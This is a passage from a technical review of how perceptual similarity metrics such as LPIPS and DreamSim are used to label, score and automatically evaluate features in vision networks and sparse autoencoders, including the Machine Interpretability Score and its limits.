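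They also tried replacing the vote with a language model that can read images. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right category 88.5% of the time when given a photograph and its 50 nearest neighbours with their labels, and 69.6% of the time without the neighbours. So the neighbours contained useful information that voting didn't use.

All these figures concern photographs with one correct label each. A learned feature may have no correct label in the reference set, or may need several, so these figures are best read as evidence about how matching works.

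### When nothing is near

A nearest-label rule without a threshold always returns a label, however poor the match. *Cross-Domain Cascaded Deep Feature Translation* (2019), a study of turning pictures of one animal into pictures of another, used LPIPS to search an entire giraffe dataset for the closest match to each zebra photograph. Each search returned a giraffe that differed from the zebra in scale, position and content. Similarly, if a reference set contained giraffes but no zebras, the rule could label a zebra feature "giraffe".

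A feature should be left unlabelled when even its smallest distance to a reference image is too large. Geirhos and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that images from unfamiliar categories lay farther from their nearest neighbours than images from familiar ones. But a threshold chosen for one metric can't be reused for another, because a distance of 0.4 in LPIPS doesn't represent the same amount of difference as 0.4 in DreamSim. One way to set the threshold is to measure how far each reference image of a zebra, for example, is from the nearest other zebra, and choose a value that would accept most of them.

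In the invented example, "zebra" passes a threshold of 0.35 under the nearest-image rule, but neither label passes under the mean. With a threshold of 0.42, "striped fabric" passes under the mean. The threshold and the combining rule must therefore be chosen together.

A threshold also can't correct for a reference set that lacks the right kind of label. ImageNet's categories are mostly objects and animals, so a reference set built from them has no label for stripes, fur texture or the colour green. A feature that responds to stripes may fall well within the threshold for "zebra", leading the researcher to confidently label it as an animal feature.

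### Intra-LPIPS: nearest-reference assignment in published use

Researchers in image generation have used nearest-reference assignment for years, for a purpose unrelated to learned features. In *Few-shot Image Generation via Cross-domain Correspondence*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2021) adapted a generator trained on a large set of images, such as photographs of faces, to a new style using just ten examples, such as portraits by Modigliani. A generator adapted this way often memorises the ten examples and reproduces them with small changes, and they wanted to measure how badly this happens.

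To compute the measure now known as Intra-LPIPS, a researcher generates 1,000 images and groups each with the training image at the smallest LPIPS distance, so ten training images give up to ten clusters. The researcher then averages the LPIPS distance between pairs of images within each cluster, and averages those values across clusters. A generator that only copies its training images scores zero, and a higher score means more variety.

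The assignment step is needed because an average over all pairs would miss the copying. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Image Generation* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2022) points out that this average shows whether the generated images differ from one another, not whether they have collapsed onto the training images. If a generator copies each of ten paintings 100 times, about 90% of the pairs are copies of two different paintings, so the average is high even though every image is a copy.

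On the Modigliani portraits, the gap between two methods is far wider by Intra-LPIPS, which sorts the images first, than by the ordinary average. Using the ordinary average, Zhao and colleagues got 0.58 for a generator that had simply continued its training on the ten portraits, and 0.62 for the method of Ojha and colleagues. Using Intra-LPIPS, Ojha and colleagues got 0.41 and 0.60 for the same two methods. The figures come from separate papers, so the runs may differ in detail.

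Intra-LPIPS is the simplest form of steps 4 to 6 of the labelling procedure, with one reference image per label and no threshold. Zhao and colleagues give pseudo-code for two training images. A generated image joins the first cluster if it is closer to the first training image, and otherwise it joins the second, even if it resembles neither.

Ojha and colleagues looked at which images ended up in each cluster. The closest image to a cluster's central training image was very similar to it for generators that had memorised their examples, but clearly different for the researchers' own generator. Some generators left some clusters empty.

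This doesn't matter for a measure of variety, which only needs a consistent way to sort the images, but it would be a serious fault in a labelling method. If the ten portraits had names and each generated image took the name of its nearest portrait, the generator whose output departed further from the portraits would produce images that only faintly resembled the ones they were named after. Intra-LPIPS shows that nearest-reference assignment is easy to do at scale, but its success as a measure of variety isn't evidence that the assigned labels are right.

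### The Interpretability Index

The simplest published score for step 3, the coherence test, is Klindt and colleagues' Interpretability Index, which averages the similarity between each pair of a feature's top five images. It takes little compute because five images make only ten pairs.

The index can use one of three kinds of similarity between two images. The colour version compares their average colours, the LPIPS version uses the LPIPS distance, and the category version gives 1 if they share a label and 0 if they don't. The index has arbitrary units, so scores are comparable only if they use the same kind of similarity. Scores based on LPIPS are below zero, and a score closer to zero means that the images are more alike.

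Klindt and colleagues used the index to test whether directions in activation space are more coherent than single neurons. They studied an early layer of ResNet50, a convolutional network trained to classify the small CIFAR-10 images into ten categories. They chose an early layer because LPIPS matched human choices in the forced-choice test better there than in later layers.

They used K-means, a standard clustering method, to find candidate directions. It sorts the activation vectors of many images into K groups so that the vectors in each group point in similar directions, and the centre of each group serves as a learned feature. The K-means directions had a mean index of −0.0159. The best sparse autoencoder they trained reached −0.0188, better than the single neurons but worse than K-means. K-means also beat three older methods of finding directions, and its results were similar with K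 set to 128, 256 or 512.

A further test added the standardised activations of two neurons and scored the sum as a new feature. Most sums were less coherent than the better neuron of the pair, as expected, but a good fraction were more coherent than either neuron. The room for improvement was smallest for neurons that already scored high.

The results fit the idea of superposition, but they are weaker evidence for it than they look, because K-means directions also scored above single neurons in an untrained network. At least part of the gap must therefore come from the images and the network's architecture rather than from learning. Training did change what the features had in common. In the simulated forced-choice test, colour predicted the untrained network's features best, while category labels became more useful after training.

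The index may also favour shared colour over shared category. In the same simulated test, the advantage of K-means over single neurons was largest when similarity meant matching colour and smallest when it meant sharing a category. When Klindt and colleagues mapped the top-activating images by LPIPS distance, colour strongly affected an image's position, and category affected it less. A feature whose top images are a frog, a lawn and a green car may therefore score well. The score would be fair, since the images share a colour, but labelling the feature from a reference set of objects would produce "frog" or "car".

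K-means may also have a built-in advantage. It groups images that produce similar activations in an early layer of one network, and LPIPS measures how similar images are by comparing their activations in another. Both probably pick up some of the same low-level similarities, which would raise the score even if people don't find the features easier to understand.

### The MonoSemanticity score

The Interpretability Index uses only five of the images that activate a feature. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* that no fixed number of top images suits every feature, because some features are much more specialised than others. Their MonoSemanticity score uses a whole dataset and weights each image by how strongly it activates the feature.

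The calculation starts with an image encoder, which supplies the embeddings. For every pair of images n and m, sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The feature's activations are then rescaled so that the weakest in the dataset is 0 and the strongest is 1. The weight of a pair is the product of its two rescaled activations, rₙₘ = ãₙãₘ, and the score is the weighted average similarity:

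MS = Σ rₙₘ sₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ

with both sums running over all pairs of different images.

Suppose a dataset has three images, two zebras and a teapot, with rescaled activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The similarity between the zebras is 0.9, and the teapot's similarity is 0.2 to the first zebra and 0.1 to the second. The pair of zebras has a weight of 0.8, and the pairs with the teapot have weights of 0.1 and 0.08. The weighted average similarity is about 0.76, compared with 0.40 if all three pairs counted equally.

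Pach and colleagues mostly used DINOv2 as the encoder, so strictly speaking the score measures embedding similarity rather than perceptual distance. DreamSim also compares embeddings and could replace DINOv2 without any other change to the formula.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* compared the score with human judgement on Mechanical Turk. The 71 participants saw two grids at a time, each with the 16 top-activating images of one feature, and answered the question "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same ..." (the wording is in the appendix). The study covered 1,000 pairs of features and used the majority of three answers for each pair. At two cents an answer, the judgements cost about 60 dollars.

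The majority chose the feature with the higher score 82.8% of the time. The rate was 56.6%, not much better than guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

The overall figure somewhat overstates the score's reliability, because Pach and colleagues chose the pairs so that large and small differences were about equally common. Scores for features from the autoencoders they trained on the last layer of CLIP typically averaged around 0.2, with a standard deviation a little below that. Two features picked at random would often differ by less than 0.2, and for such pairs people agreed with the score only 56% to 66% of the time. The score is good at separating very coherent features from incoherent ones, but much less reliable for ranking features with similar scores.

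Pach and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders produce far more coherent features than a model's own neurons. In five layers of CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Even with an autoencoder no wider than the original layer, about 90% of the features scored above the original neurons.

The original neurons' scores, however, are suspiciously uniform, averaging 0.0135 with a standard deviation of only about 0.0003. This is probably because an ordinary neuron activates moderately on most images. The 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set form about 1.25 billion pairs, while the top 16 images form only 120. If most pairs have a substantial weight, the top images hardly affect the score, which is then close to the average similarity of two random photographs. An autoencoder feature is exactly zero for most images,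 so most pairs don't count toward its score. Some of the difference between autoencoders and neurons may therefore reflect how rarely a feature is active rather than how alike its top images are.

The choice of encoder also shifts the whole scale. With CLIP instead of DINOv2, the same original neurons average about 0.48, and autoencoder features average roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Scores agree with human judgments about equally well under either encoder, so the ranking of features is reasonably stable, but the same threshold doesn't work for both. A rule that accepts features scoring above 0.3 would reject every original neuron under DINOv2 and accept nearly all of them under CLIP.

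The score can also be low because it compares whole photographs, even when a feature responds to only part of each one. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the activations for small patches of an image, whereas Pach and colleagues had mostly used one vector for the whole image. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average MonoSemanticity score ranged from 0.0004 to 0.106, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.6 in the earlier work. Two of the features in their user study responded to branches and to water, which often fill only part of a photograph, so the score would probably miss what such images have in common. Cropping to the active region, step 2 of the procedure, might recover it.

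### Odd-one-out tests

A coherence score on an arbitrary scale is hard to interpret on its own. An odd-one-out test, in which an observer looks for the item that doesn't belong in a group, gives a percentage of correct answers instead. The idea predates its use on vision models. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a "word intrusion" task that Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009, in which people looked for the word that didn't belong among words a computer model had grouped under one topic.

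In *AutoPsych*, Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) propose an automated version that replaces the human participants with LPIPS or DreamSim. Their Odd-One-Out test, or O3, measures the coherence of a single unit through its top-activating images. They have so far described it only in a conference poster abstract, which gives no scores and doesn't explain how they choose the outsider.

A simple way to run such a test with a metric is to add up each image's distances to the others and pick the image with the largest total. If two zebras are 0.2 apart and a teapot is 0.6 from one and 0.7 from the other, the totals are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3, so the teapot is the odd one out. The score expected from guessing is the same for every metric, so it serves as a baseline. The result still depends on which outsider is chosen, since a horse among zebras is much harder to find than a teapot.

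Issa and colleagues' second test, the cross-odd-one-out test (xO3), measures the diversity of a set of units as a stand-in for how many distinct concepts they cover. The odd one out presumably comes from another unit in the set, so the similarity metric would fail to identify it when the two units respond to the same thing.

Neither the Interpretability Index nor the MonoSemanticity score can detect this kind of repetition. An autoencoder with a thousand features that all respond to zebras would score very well on both. A poor result on the cross test would be a warning that many features will get the same label, either because they are duplicates or because the metric doesn't capture how they differ.

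Issa and colleagues say an advantage of their tests is that they need no written descriptions, so they aren't limited to concepts that people can put into words. That is a good reason to use the tests for scoring, but it also means that they don't provide a name for a feature.

### Why a coherent feature can still have several labels

A high coherence score justifies looking for a single label but doesn't determine which label is right, because the score depends only on the distances among the top-activating images. Replacing the word "zebra" with "stripes" in the reference set doesn't change those distances.

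*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that shows the problem with real data. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for CUB, a dataset of bird photographs in which annotators marked each bird's species and visible attributes. They labelled features by finding annotated attributes that most of a feature's top-activating images share, and measured no distances. The top images for feature 511 show several species of gull, all grey above and white below. "Gull" and "grey above, white below" both fit, and measuring how alike the pictures look cannot determine which label is right.

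Images outside the top group are more informative. Chatzoudis and colleagues counted how often the feature was active for each species. It was active for 97% of Western gulls, 77% of least terns, 77% of mallards and about half of horned puffins, but almost never for warblers or hummingbirds. The label "gull" is therefore too narrow. "Grey above, white below" suits the terns but doesn't describe a mallard well, so the true label may not be among the species names or in the attribute list.

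The right level of detail for a label can be just as uncertain. Pach and colleagues describe an autoencoder feature for golden retrievers. When they raised its activation inside a model that answers questions about images, the model's answers could shift to dogs in general. They suggest that the language part of the model may not distinguish breeds finely enough. "Dog" may therefore describe the feature's effect better than "golden retriever", even though golden retrievers are what activate it.

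*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) compared image similarity with label similarity for 500 random pairs of neurons from the last layer of a ResNet-50, using each neuron's top ten images and its automatically generated label. The correlation was 0.44. Neurons with similar images therefore tend to get similar labels, but image similarity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in label similarity. Some of the rest is probably noise in the labels.

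Chiaburu and colleagues found no such link when they compared whole autoencoders. They had a language model write a description of each feature from captions of image patches, then use the description to predict how strongly new patches would activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions didn't correlate with the MonoSemanticity score. The combination with the highest MonoSemanticity score, 0.106, had a prediction score of 0.16, while the one with the highest prediction score, 0.43, had a MonoSemanticity score of 0.001. This is weak evidence about individual features, since the comparison uses averages, the MonoSemanticity scores were all close to zero, and the captions lose visual detail. Still, the result doesn't support using coherence to predict whether a feature will be easy to describe.

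Besides supplying nearest neighbours, a labelled reference set can be used to test features directly. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) runs the annotated images through the model and checks whether a feature is active for the images that have a given attribute. It scores each match by F1, which combines the share of active images that have the attribute with the share of images with the attribute that are active. If a feature is active for 50 images, 40 of them striped, and the set contains 80 striped images, the shares are 0.8 and 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. The method can also match one attribute to several features together, in case no single feature covers it.

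This approach doesn't use visual distance, and unlike nearest-reference assignment, it takes into account images that don't activate the feature. However, it needs annotations for every attribute that might matter, whereas a perceptual metric needs only a few example images for each label.

A researcher can test a label on new images, however the label was produced. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which takes its labels from text, uses an image generator to make pictures of the proposed label and checks whether they activate the feature more than unrelated pictures do. For the invented feature, this test can't distinguish "zebra" from "striped fabric", because pictures of either would pass. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* includes a stricter test, which uses pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute. A suitable pair here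 would be a photograph of a zebra and the same photograph with the stripes edited out. If the feature responds just as strongly to the edited photograph, "striped fabric" is the wrong label.

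## The case for letting a metric stand in for human judges

In the forced-choice test, a unit's score is the share of trials in which people pick the image that activates it. The score depends only on these choices, so a metric that makes the same choices as people, even if it reaches them differently, gives every unit the same score. A researcher can then draw the same conclusions at a tiny fraction of the cost.

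The test measures only predictability, so for labelling, such a metric can at most be a low-effort way to find the features worth naming.

The strength of the argument depends on which human results the metric has to match. If people and a metric each get eight out of ten trials right but miss different ones, their scores are identical, yet they make the same choice on only six trials. A metric can also match people's average for a whole network while being wrong about many of its units. The published evidence covers overall scores, individual trials, network averages and individual units, and the results differ a lot between them.

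### The human scores

The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues supplies nearly all the human data. They released the responses for all 767 units as the ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability dataset. The nine models range from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. Some were trained on ImageNet alone and others on 400 million captioned pictures. To choose a unit, the researchers drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer. They made ten trials per unit, each with different images, and three people answered each trial.

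People were correct about 80% of the time for every model when the references were photographs, and few of the differences between models were statistically significant. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Individual units differed much more, even within one model, so a useful metric has to capture how easy people find each unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether people did better on units whose activation is concentrated in one part of the image, and on units that respond to few images. Neither property was meaningfully related to the human scores. A metric that predicts the scores must therefore measure something that these two properties don't capture.

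### LPIPS and the choices people made

Klindt and colleagues were the first to try a perceptual metric on this dataset. They gave LPIPS the query images that people had judged, applied the nearest-image rule, and checked whether it picked the same images as people did.

The result is an AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well a score separates two kinds of case. It equals the probability that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC reached 0.71 for two early layers of a ResNet-50, but LPIPS matched human judgments less well in later layers.

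Klindt and colleagues call this a good first proxy with room for improvement. An AUC of 0.71 is modest, but no metric could reach 1 because people disagree with one another on some trials. The decline in later layers is expected, because early layers mostly respond to colours, edges and textures, while later ones respond more to objects, whose changing poses and positions LPIPS handles badly.

The method also couldn't rank the units that scored 100%, which was a common result because LPIPS often chose correctly on every trial for a unit. This is one reason Klindt and colleagues preferred their Interpretability Index for comparing features.

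### How the Machine Interpretability Score works

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues published a fuller replacement for the human judges, the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). It uses DreamSim instead of LPIPS, includes weakly as well as strongly activating examples, and gives a probability for each trial instead of marking it right or wrong.

A researcher first builds the trials by running ImageNet's training images through the network and taking the 200 that activate the unit most and the 200 that activate it least. In each group, the 180 most extreme images serve as examples and the other 20 as queries. These make 20 trials, each with nine strongly activating examples (E⁺), nine weakly activating examples (E⁻), one strongly activating query (q⁺) and one weakly activating query (q⁻). The researcher distributes the examples so that every trial covers a similar range of activations.

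The score then takes four calculations. They use f(q, e), the DreamSim similarity between a query q and an example e, which is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

1. Average the query's similarity to the nine examples in a set: s(q, E) = (1/9) Σ f(q, e).
2. For each query, subtract its similarity to the weak set from its similarity to the strong set: Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).
3. Turn the difference between the two queries into a probability of choosing correctly: p = σ(α · (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).
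4. Average p over the 20 trials. The result is the unit's MIS.

The constant α controls how quickly the probability moves away from 50% as the difference grows. It is the only parameter that Zimmermann and colleagues fitted to human data. They used a random 5% of the units, about 38, and chose α so that the method's scores covered roughly the same range as people's. Fitting only one parameter leaves little room to overfit the human scores.

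The reported value, α = 0.16, can't be right if the equation is taken literally. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) can't exceed 4, and no unit could score above σ(0.16 × 4), or about 0.65. Yet the paper reports averages of 0.99 for its easiest units. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, an earlier version of the work by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, has the same equation and value. Dividing by 0.16 produces scores in the reported range, so α is most likely a divisor.

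For the stripes feature, the two queries might be a pedestrian crossing and a bowl of soup. If the crossing has an average similarity of 0.45 to the zebras and striped shirts and 0.25 to the pictures of fog and bare walls, its Δ is 0.20. If the soup's averages are 0.20 and 0.32, its Δ is −0.12. The two Δs differ by 0.32. Dividing that by 0.16 gives 2, for a probability of σ(2), or about 0.88. Multiplying by 0.16 instead would give about 0.51, which is close to chance even though the case is fairly clear.

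Because the MIS averages probabilities, it can distinguish between units with the same number of correct answers. Suppose a metric picks the correct query in all 20 trials for each of two units, by a difference of 0.1 for one unit and 0.6 for the other. Their MIS values are about 0.65 and 0.98.

Because the first calculation averages similarities, the MIS can understate how predictable a polysemantic feature is. Suppose that four of the nine examples for the neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars show cars, and the other five show animals. A new photograph of a car has a similarity of 0.6 to the cars and 0.2 to the animals. The nearest-image rule uses the 0.6, whereas the MIS uses the average, 0.38.

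The formula also allows the metric to succeed by elimination. If the strongly activating query is equally similar to both sets, its Δ is 0, but the probability is still 0.88 when the other query is closer to the weak set by 0.32. People can use the same shortcut, and a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) confirms that they do better than chance without informative strong examples. A stand-in for people should arguably share the shortcut, but the shortcut makes a high score, whether from the metric or from people, weaker evidence that anyone could tell what the feature responds to.

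### How closely the scores agree

Zimmermann and colleagues computed the MIS for the units in the human dataset and compared it with the human scores. They then did the same with LPIPS and DISTS in place of DreamSim. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would mean that the machine and human scores lie exactly on a rising straight line.

| Metric used in the MIS | Averages of whole models | Averages of 20 groups of units | Single units |
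|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | 0.95 | about 0.5 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The last column matters most for labelling, since a researcher labels single features. Squaring each correlation in that column gives the share of the variation in human scores that the metric accounts for, which is 64% for DreamSim, 49% for DISTS and about 25% for LPIPS.

The metrics rank in the same order here as on NIGHTS, perhaps because DISTS and DreamSim again benefit from tolerating differences in position. But there are only three metrics, and they differ in many other ways, so this isn't enough to show that a better score on similarity judgements leads to a better MIS.

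No metric could reach 1 in the last column, because each human score is based on about 30 answers and is therefore noisy. For a unit on which people would choose correctly 80% of the time in the long run, the standard error with 30 answers is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 percentage points. Two runs of the same experiment could easily give that unit scores of 73% and 87%.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated the effect of this noise by simulation. They treated each unit's measured score as the true probability of a correct answer, drew 30 random answers with that probability, and repeated this 1,000 times. The resulting noise ceiling was about 0.82, so DreamSim's 0.80 is nearly as high as this dataset allows.

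This is the best evidence for the view. On these units, the MIS can hardly be distinguished from a perfect predictor of the human scores. But the ceiling is low because each unit has so few answers. With 300 answers per unit, the ceiling would rise, and DreamSim's correlation might keep up or fall behind. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that showing an improvement over DreamSim may require more human data.

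The comparison is also between scores, and a correlation between scores does not show whether DreamSim and people make the same mistakes. Klindt and colleagues compared individual choices, but used LPIPS, the weakest of the three metrics.

### Why averages look better than they should

The three metrics perform about equally well when averaged over whole models, but LPIPS does far worse than DreamSim on single units.

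A metric's errors on individual units tend to cancel when its scores are averaged over a model. If the score is 0.15 too high for one unit and 0.15 too low for another, the average for the pair is exactly right. If errors on single units are typically about 0.10 and unrelated to one another, the average over 84 units, roughly the number tested per model, is off by about 0.10/√84, or 0.01. Averaging does not remove errors that push the scores of most of a model's units in the same direction.

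The middle column of the table shows this effect within one set of units. In the earlier version of the paper, Zimmermann and colleagues sorted the units by their MIS, divided them into 20 equal groups of about 38 units and averaged the human scores in each group. Grouping raised the correlation for DreamSim from 0.80 to 0.99, with the same units and human answers, and for LPIPS from about 0.5 to 0.95. Averaging hides noise in the human scores, which a researcher would be glad to remove, but it hides the metric's own error equally well.

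The spread of the model averages probably also raises the correlation of 0.98. The human study tested two of its models in several settings, so there are 14 conditions to compare. The extra conditions presumably include the harder versions of the test, on which people did much worse. All nine models scored about 80% on the ordinary version, so the harder versions may account for much of the variation in the averages. If the metric's score also falls when the test gets harder for people, that counts in its favour. But if the correlation depends partly on those falls, it is weaker evidence that the metric can rank nine similar models.

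If the metric's scores and the human scores both followed a normal distribution, with correlation r between them, the probability that a unit in the metric's top half is also in the human top half would be 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is about 67% for LPIPS, 75% for DISTS and 80% for DreamSim, compared with 50% for picking at random. These are approximations because the real scores are skewed, and noise in the human data causes some of the mismatches. Still, if a researcher relied on LPIPS because of its 0.98 and chose its top half of units to label, about a third of them would be units that people found harder than the median unit.

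### Predicting human scores in advance

A correlation with existing data can make a method look better than it is, because its designers knew the data when they made their choices. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also made predictions about units that nobody had tested yet.

They computed the MIS for all the remaining units of GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, and picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network. The highest-scoring units averaged 0.99 in both networks. The lowest-scoring units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in the ResNet-50, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They then ran the usual forced-choice test on these 168 units with 236 people on Mechanical Turk.

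People did best on the units with the highest MIS, worst on those with the lowest, and in between on the randomly chosen units from the 2023 dataset. These differences were significant. The average human scores were close to the predicted ones, and the correlation between the MIS and the human scores across the new units was 0.85.

The sample contains only the clearest and the most confusing units, and a correlation rises when the middle cases are missing. A metric that could only tell these two groups apart would do well here, so the correlation of 0.85 doesn't mean that the metric does better on new units than on old ones.

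The closeness of the averages is more impressive. The highest scores among thousands of units tend to be overestimates and the lowest underestimates, so human scores for those units would normally fall closer to the middle. Instead, they stayed close to the predictions, which suggests that the MIS is rarely far off at the extremes, at least in these two networks. Researchers would also use the score this way in practice, scanning a whole network and keeping the best units.

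Because nobody altered the units, the experiment is better understood as a prediction that came true, although Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as causal, or interventional.

They also applied the MIS to synthesised visualisations, keeping α and every other setting the same. Across models, its correlation with people was 0.95. They report no figure for single units, so errors on them may cancel out here as well.

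### What 835 models show

Scoring units with a metric instead of human judges takes very little time and computation. DreamSim turns every image into an embedding, which a researcher can compute once and store, so each comparison is a quick calculation with two stored vectors. Scoring every unit of a model on one graphics processor takes less than an hour on average. Zimmermann and colleagues put the total for all their experiments, including the scoring of all 835 models, at about 1,000 processor hours.

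The average MIS of these models ranges from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. The best units score about 0.95 in nearly every model, so the models differ mostly in their worst units. In the models with the widest spread, the scores form two clusters, the lower one just above 0.5. A low average may therefore mean that a model has a group of nearly unpredictable units alongside many ordinary ones. This would help with labelling, because a researcher could set that group aside and work on the rest.

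Models that classify ImageNet more accurately tend to have a lower average MIS, with a correlation of about −0.5. GoogLeNet has an accuracy of 69.2% and an average MIS of 0.908. One of the most accurate models, a version of CAFormer, reaches 88.1% with an average MIS of 0.864. The human study had found no relation between accuracy and predictability when people used photographs, but it tested only nine models, which is too few to detect a moderate trend.

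This finding depends on the metric being equally accurate for all 835 models, and people have judged units from only a handful of them. If the units of better classifiers respond to things that look different but that people recognise as belonging together, DreamSim would underrate those units. The MIS would then fall even if people understood the units as well as before. A large bias is less likely because the nine models in the human study included vision transformers and networks trained on captions, and the MIS tracked their averages well. This doesn't rule out a small bias, which could matter because the whole range of averages is only 0.11.

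Averaging also strengthens the correlations between layers' scores and their depth or width. Zimmermann and colleagues found that scores start high in the first layers, dip, rise through most of the network and fall again near the end. Wider layers also score higher, as superposition would predict, because fewer features have to share neurons when a layer has more of them. For convolutional and linear layers, scores averaged over groups of layers had correlations of 0.85 with depth and 0.94 with width. For individual layers, the correlations drop to 0.38 and 0.26, so a layer's depth or width is a poor predictor of how its units will score.

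A metric can also settle questions that would take too many human judgements. Researchers who develop sparse autoencoders, for example, have struggled to show that one design yields more interpretable features than another, because each comparison needs so many judgements. The exploratory test that found no systematic advantage for autoencoders used the MIS, but the GoogLeNet layer in that test already averaged 0.91. On a ResNet-50 layer that averaged 0.854, autoencoders with ten times as many features as the layer had units scored up to 0.922. Sparser autoencoders mostly scored higher, from 0.892 with 233 active features per input to 0.922 with 41.

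Zimmermann and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually train networks to have a high MIS, but they acknowledge the danger. The metric's agreement with people was measured on networks that had not been trained to score well on it. A network trained to raise its MIS might score well while its workings remain obscure. Filling the network with colour detectors, for example, would be an easy way to raise the score. Someone could then mistake the high score for a sign that the network is safe to trust.

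### High scores without learned categories

Zimmermann and colleagues also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 epochs of training (full passes through the training images). Its average MIS was already above chance before training, when the weights were still random. The images that activated its units showed a strong dependence on colour.

The average rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, mainly because of the later layers. It then fell for the rest of training, while the network got better at classifying photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which only weakly indicate a category (a lot of blue makes a fish more likely), and then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to understand. The units whose scores fell most fit this explanation, since their top-activating images had an obvious common theme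 after one epoch and a much less clear one by the end of training.

The untrained network's score may be correct. A random filter weighs red, green and blue unequally, so the images that activate it most will often share a colour. Both a person and DreamSim can use that colour to choose the right query. The human dataset contains no untrained networks, but people would probably do better than chance on one.

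The result rules out a common reading of a high MIS as evidence that a unit represents a category the network has learned, because a network with random weights has learned nothing about frogs, lawns or cars. As with the Interpretability Index, a unit that responds to green could score well and still get the label "frog" from a reference set of objects.

In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) removed varying shares of GoogLeNet's weights and computed the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of each resulting network. Some of the networks they didn't retrain still had a high MIS with an accuracy of about 0.1%, which is chance level for a thousand categories. Across all the networks, the correlation between the share of weights removed and the MIS was only 0.09. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that a network that mainly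 distinguishes colours could be useless as a classifier and still have very predictable units.

Von Rad and Seuffert found the opposite problem in GoogLeNet's final layer. Each unit there stands for one ImageNet category, so its label is known in advance, and its top-activating images should mostly belong to that category. They expected high scores, but the final layer's MIS was low in every network they tested. In the three networks they examined more closely, units that recognised their category well scored no higher than units that recognised it badly.

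They don't explain the low scores. One possible reason is that photographs of the same category can look very different. Another is that a final-layer unit is close to zero for almost every image outside its category, so its weakly activating examples may be an arbitrary mixture. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the last layer of every model, so there are no human scores to show whether people would also struggle with these units. Until someone collects those scores, a researcher who discards every unit below some MIS may discard units that already have a correct name.

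## The case that looking alike is not meaning the same

Using perceptual distance as a stand-in for meaning assumes both that images close together share a meaning and that images sharing a meaning are close together. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Photographs of zebras and striped shirts can be close despite belonging to different categories, and photographs of different lamps may be far apart.

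Naming a feature after its nearest reference images copies a label from one image to another, so the name can be wrong if images that are close don't share a meaning. Discarding features with low coherence or a low MIS relies on the converse, that images with a shared meaning look alike. When they don't, a researcher throws away features that could have been named correctly. This may happen with GoogLeNet's final-layer units, which stand for known categories but score low.

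### Alike in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in an essay reprinted in 1972 that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled" until someone says in what respect two things are similar. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) sets out the argument and tries to answer it. Any two things share endlessly many properties and differ in endlessly many others. A zebra and a striped shirt both have stripes, but they also both weigh less than a lorry. Counting shared properties therefore can't show how similar two things are unless something limits which properties count, and then that limit explains the judgement and similarity adds nothing.

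A perceptual metric compares images in the same respects for every feature. For a feature that responds to stripes, a zebra should be closer to a striped shirt than to a brown horse. For a feature that responds to hoofed animals, the zebra should be closer to the horse, and a single distance measure can't produce both orders.

Medin and colleagues take the criticism seriously but still think similarity is a valid concept. Ordinary similarity judgements combine many properties, and psychologists can study how people combine them. Overall similarity is also useful because things that match in many known respects probably match in others. For example, it is sensible to be careful around an unfamiliar snake that looks like a rattlesnake.

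The same reasoning justifies copying a label from the nearest reference image, since a picture that matches a zebra photograph in outline, pattern and setting very probably shows a zebra. But Medin and colleagues add that we can infer very little when two things match in only one respect, and a feature's top-activating images may have only one thing in common.

### What a fixed distance leaves out

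LPIPS and DreamSim are symmetric, as a mathematical distance must be, so the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) showed that human similarity judgements are often asymmetric. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Other students gave higher similarity ratings when the less prominent country came first.

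The effect also appears with shapes. In one experiment, people saw two block letters for about a millisecond each and said whether they were identical. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when comparing a simpler letter with a standard that contained all its lines, such as F with E. The rate was 12.4% when the simpler letter was the standard.

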